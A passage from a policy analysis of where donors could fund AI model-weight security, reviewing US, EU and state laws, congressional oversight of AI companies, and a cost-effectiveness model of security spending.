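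The paper's list of its ten most cost-effective priorities leaves out auditing, despite its high score, because auditing is already on the list of the ten most important. A donor who read only the first list would miss the project with the best combination of scores for importance and cost-effectiveness.

### What governments and the law already contribute

Governments can pay for things that no philanthropist could, such as highly secure data centres, which IFP estimates would cost tens of billions of dollars. IFP proposes that the American government own these data centres and begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't pre-train them. The aim is to have SL5 available if a model turns out to need it, without requiring companies to use it immediately. A donor could contribute to the early design work.

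The American government has begun to pay for some of the cheaper work. According to Lawfare, the 2026 defence act requires physical and cyber security standards for AI that the Defense Department uses, and these standards will become requirements in relevant contracts. The act also requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by states. ARI, an advocacy group, claims some credit for the contract requirements in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, saying it "directly advocated" for them, but it doesn't show that Congress would have left them out otherwise.

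Contract requirements work like the liability law in the example, because a company that ignores them loses business. But they affect only companies that want to sell to the Defense Department. Because they protect the department against risks from the AI it uses, they may not cover a model under development that it has not bought.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directs agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and to develop cybersecurity standards for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration still hadn't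 published its AI framework by mid-October. The voluntary accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September is only 308 words. AP reports that it asks companies to follow safety protocols and set up internal monitoring teams, but that the administration hasn't explained how this will work.

The European Union goes further on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice must specify which attackers they plan to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. This seems stricter about insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which doesn't cover many of them. The code gives companies more freedom to decide how much protection they need against states.

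California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for protecting unreleased weights. A company can comply by describing modest protection and then providing it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would hardly change the budget of a company that already expects to lose $10 billion from a theft. SB 53 also requires companies to report certain incidents, but a theft of weights counts on its own only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might not have to report it under that provision. New York's RAISE Act will require similar published frameworks from 1 January 2027.

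These laws give donors less reason to pay companies to do what the law already requires, and more reason to fund work on standards and testing. A regulator needs some way to decide whether protection is "adequate", and a published framework is of little use if nobody checks it. But a regulator could also pay for this work itself, which would leave donors little to add.

### More attention from Congress

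At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and for details of the companies' defences. Khanna wrote that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing an advanced model's weights, and warned that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity.

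Republicans had asked similar questions in April. In letters to nine companies, publicised by Senator Banks's office (2026), they asked how the companies guarded against Chinese espionage and insiders, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for notifying the government about threats. Both parties therefore appear interested in the problem, which makes new rules more likely. If Congress is about to act anyway, a donor who funds general campaigns to get its attention may be too late to add much.

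Attention doesn't guarantee useful answers, though. In August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security failures. Both companies replied, but neither provided everything the members asked for, according to Casar's office (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Khanna's questions are also limited because companies can report only the attempts they have noticed.

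Members of the minority party usually can't force a company to answer, but Democrats will be able to from January 2027, when they take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats are already promising subpoenas and closer oversight of AI companies. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of incidents in which AI systems fail or are compromised.

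Lawmakers with these powers will need help to use them. A company that says it "invests heavily" in security has told Congress very little. Lawmakers would learn more by asking how many people can copy the weights, how fast data can leave the servers, and which outside team last tried to steal a model. A donor could pay for experts to draft such questions and judge the answers. This would be cheap, and a company is unlikely to fund people to find faults in its own testimony.

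Proposals in Congress also leave technical details to settle. A Senate bill, S. 4656, would include theft of model weights among the incidents it covers at companies that supply AI to the military. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) calls for strategies to protect weights and important technical insights from nation-states. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks or coordinate delays to reduce them. This could help because a company that slows down alone loses ground. But someone would have to define what counts as a security risk, or companies could use the exemption to limit competition.

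Congress may also concentrate on other problems. The plans that Lau and colleagues describe cover chip exports, the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive and companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Reaching SL5 could take five years or more, and attention after a scandal may fade long before then, whereas a donor can commit to funding the same work throughout.

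In the model, public action can make outside money either less or more valuable. For the ordinary protection in the example, research that doubles the effect of spending reduces the expected total loss by $1.31 billion. If a law has already doubled the company's private loss, the same research reduces the expected total loss by only $926 million, almost a third less, because the company is already better protected.

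The opposite can happen when no company yet buys a particular defence against states. Suppose the first dollar spent on it would save the company only 40 cents. Research that doubled the defence's effect would raise the saving to 80 cents, as would a law that doubled the company's own loss from a theft, but neither alone would lead the company to buy any. With both, the first dollar would save $1.60, so the company would spend $662 million on the defence, and the chance of theft by a state would fall from 20% to 15.8%.
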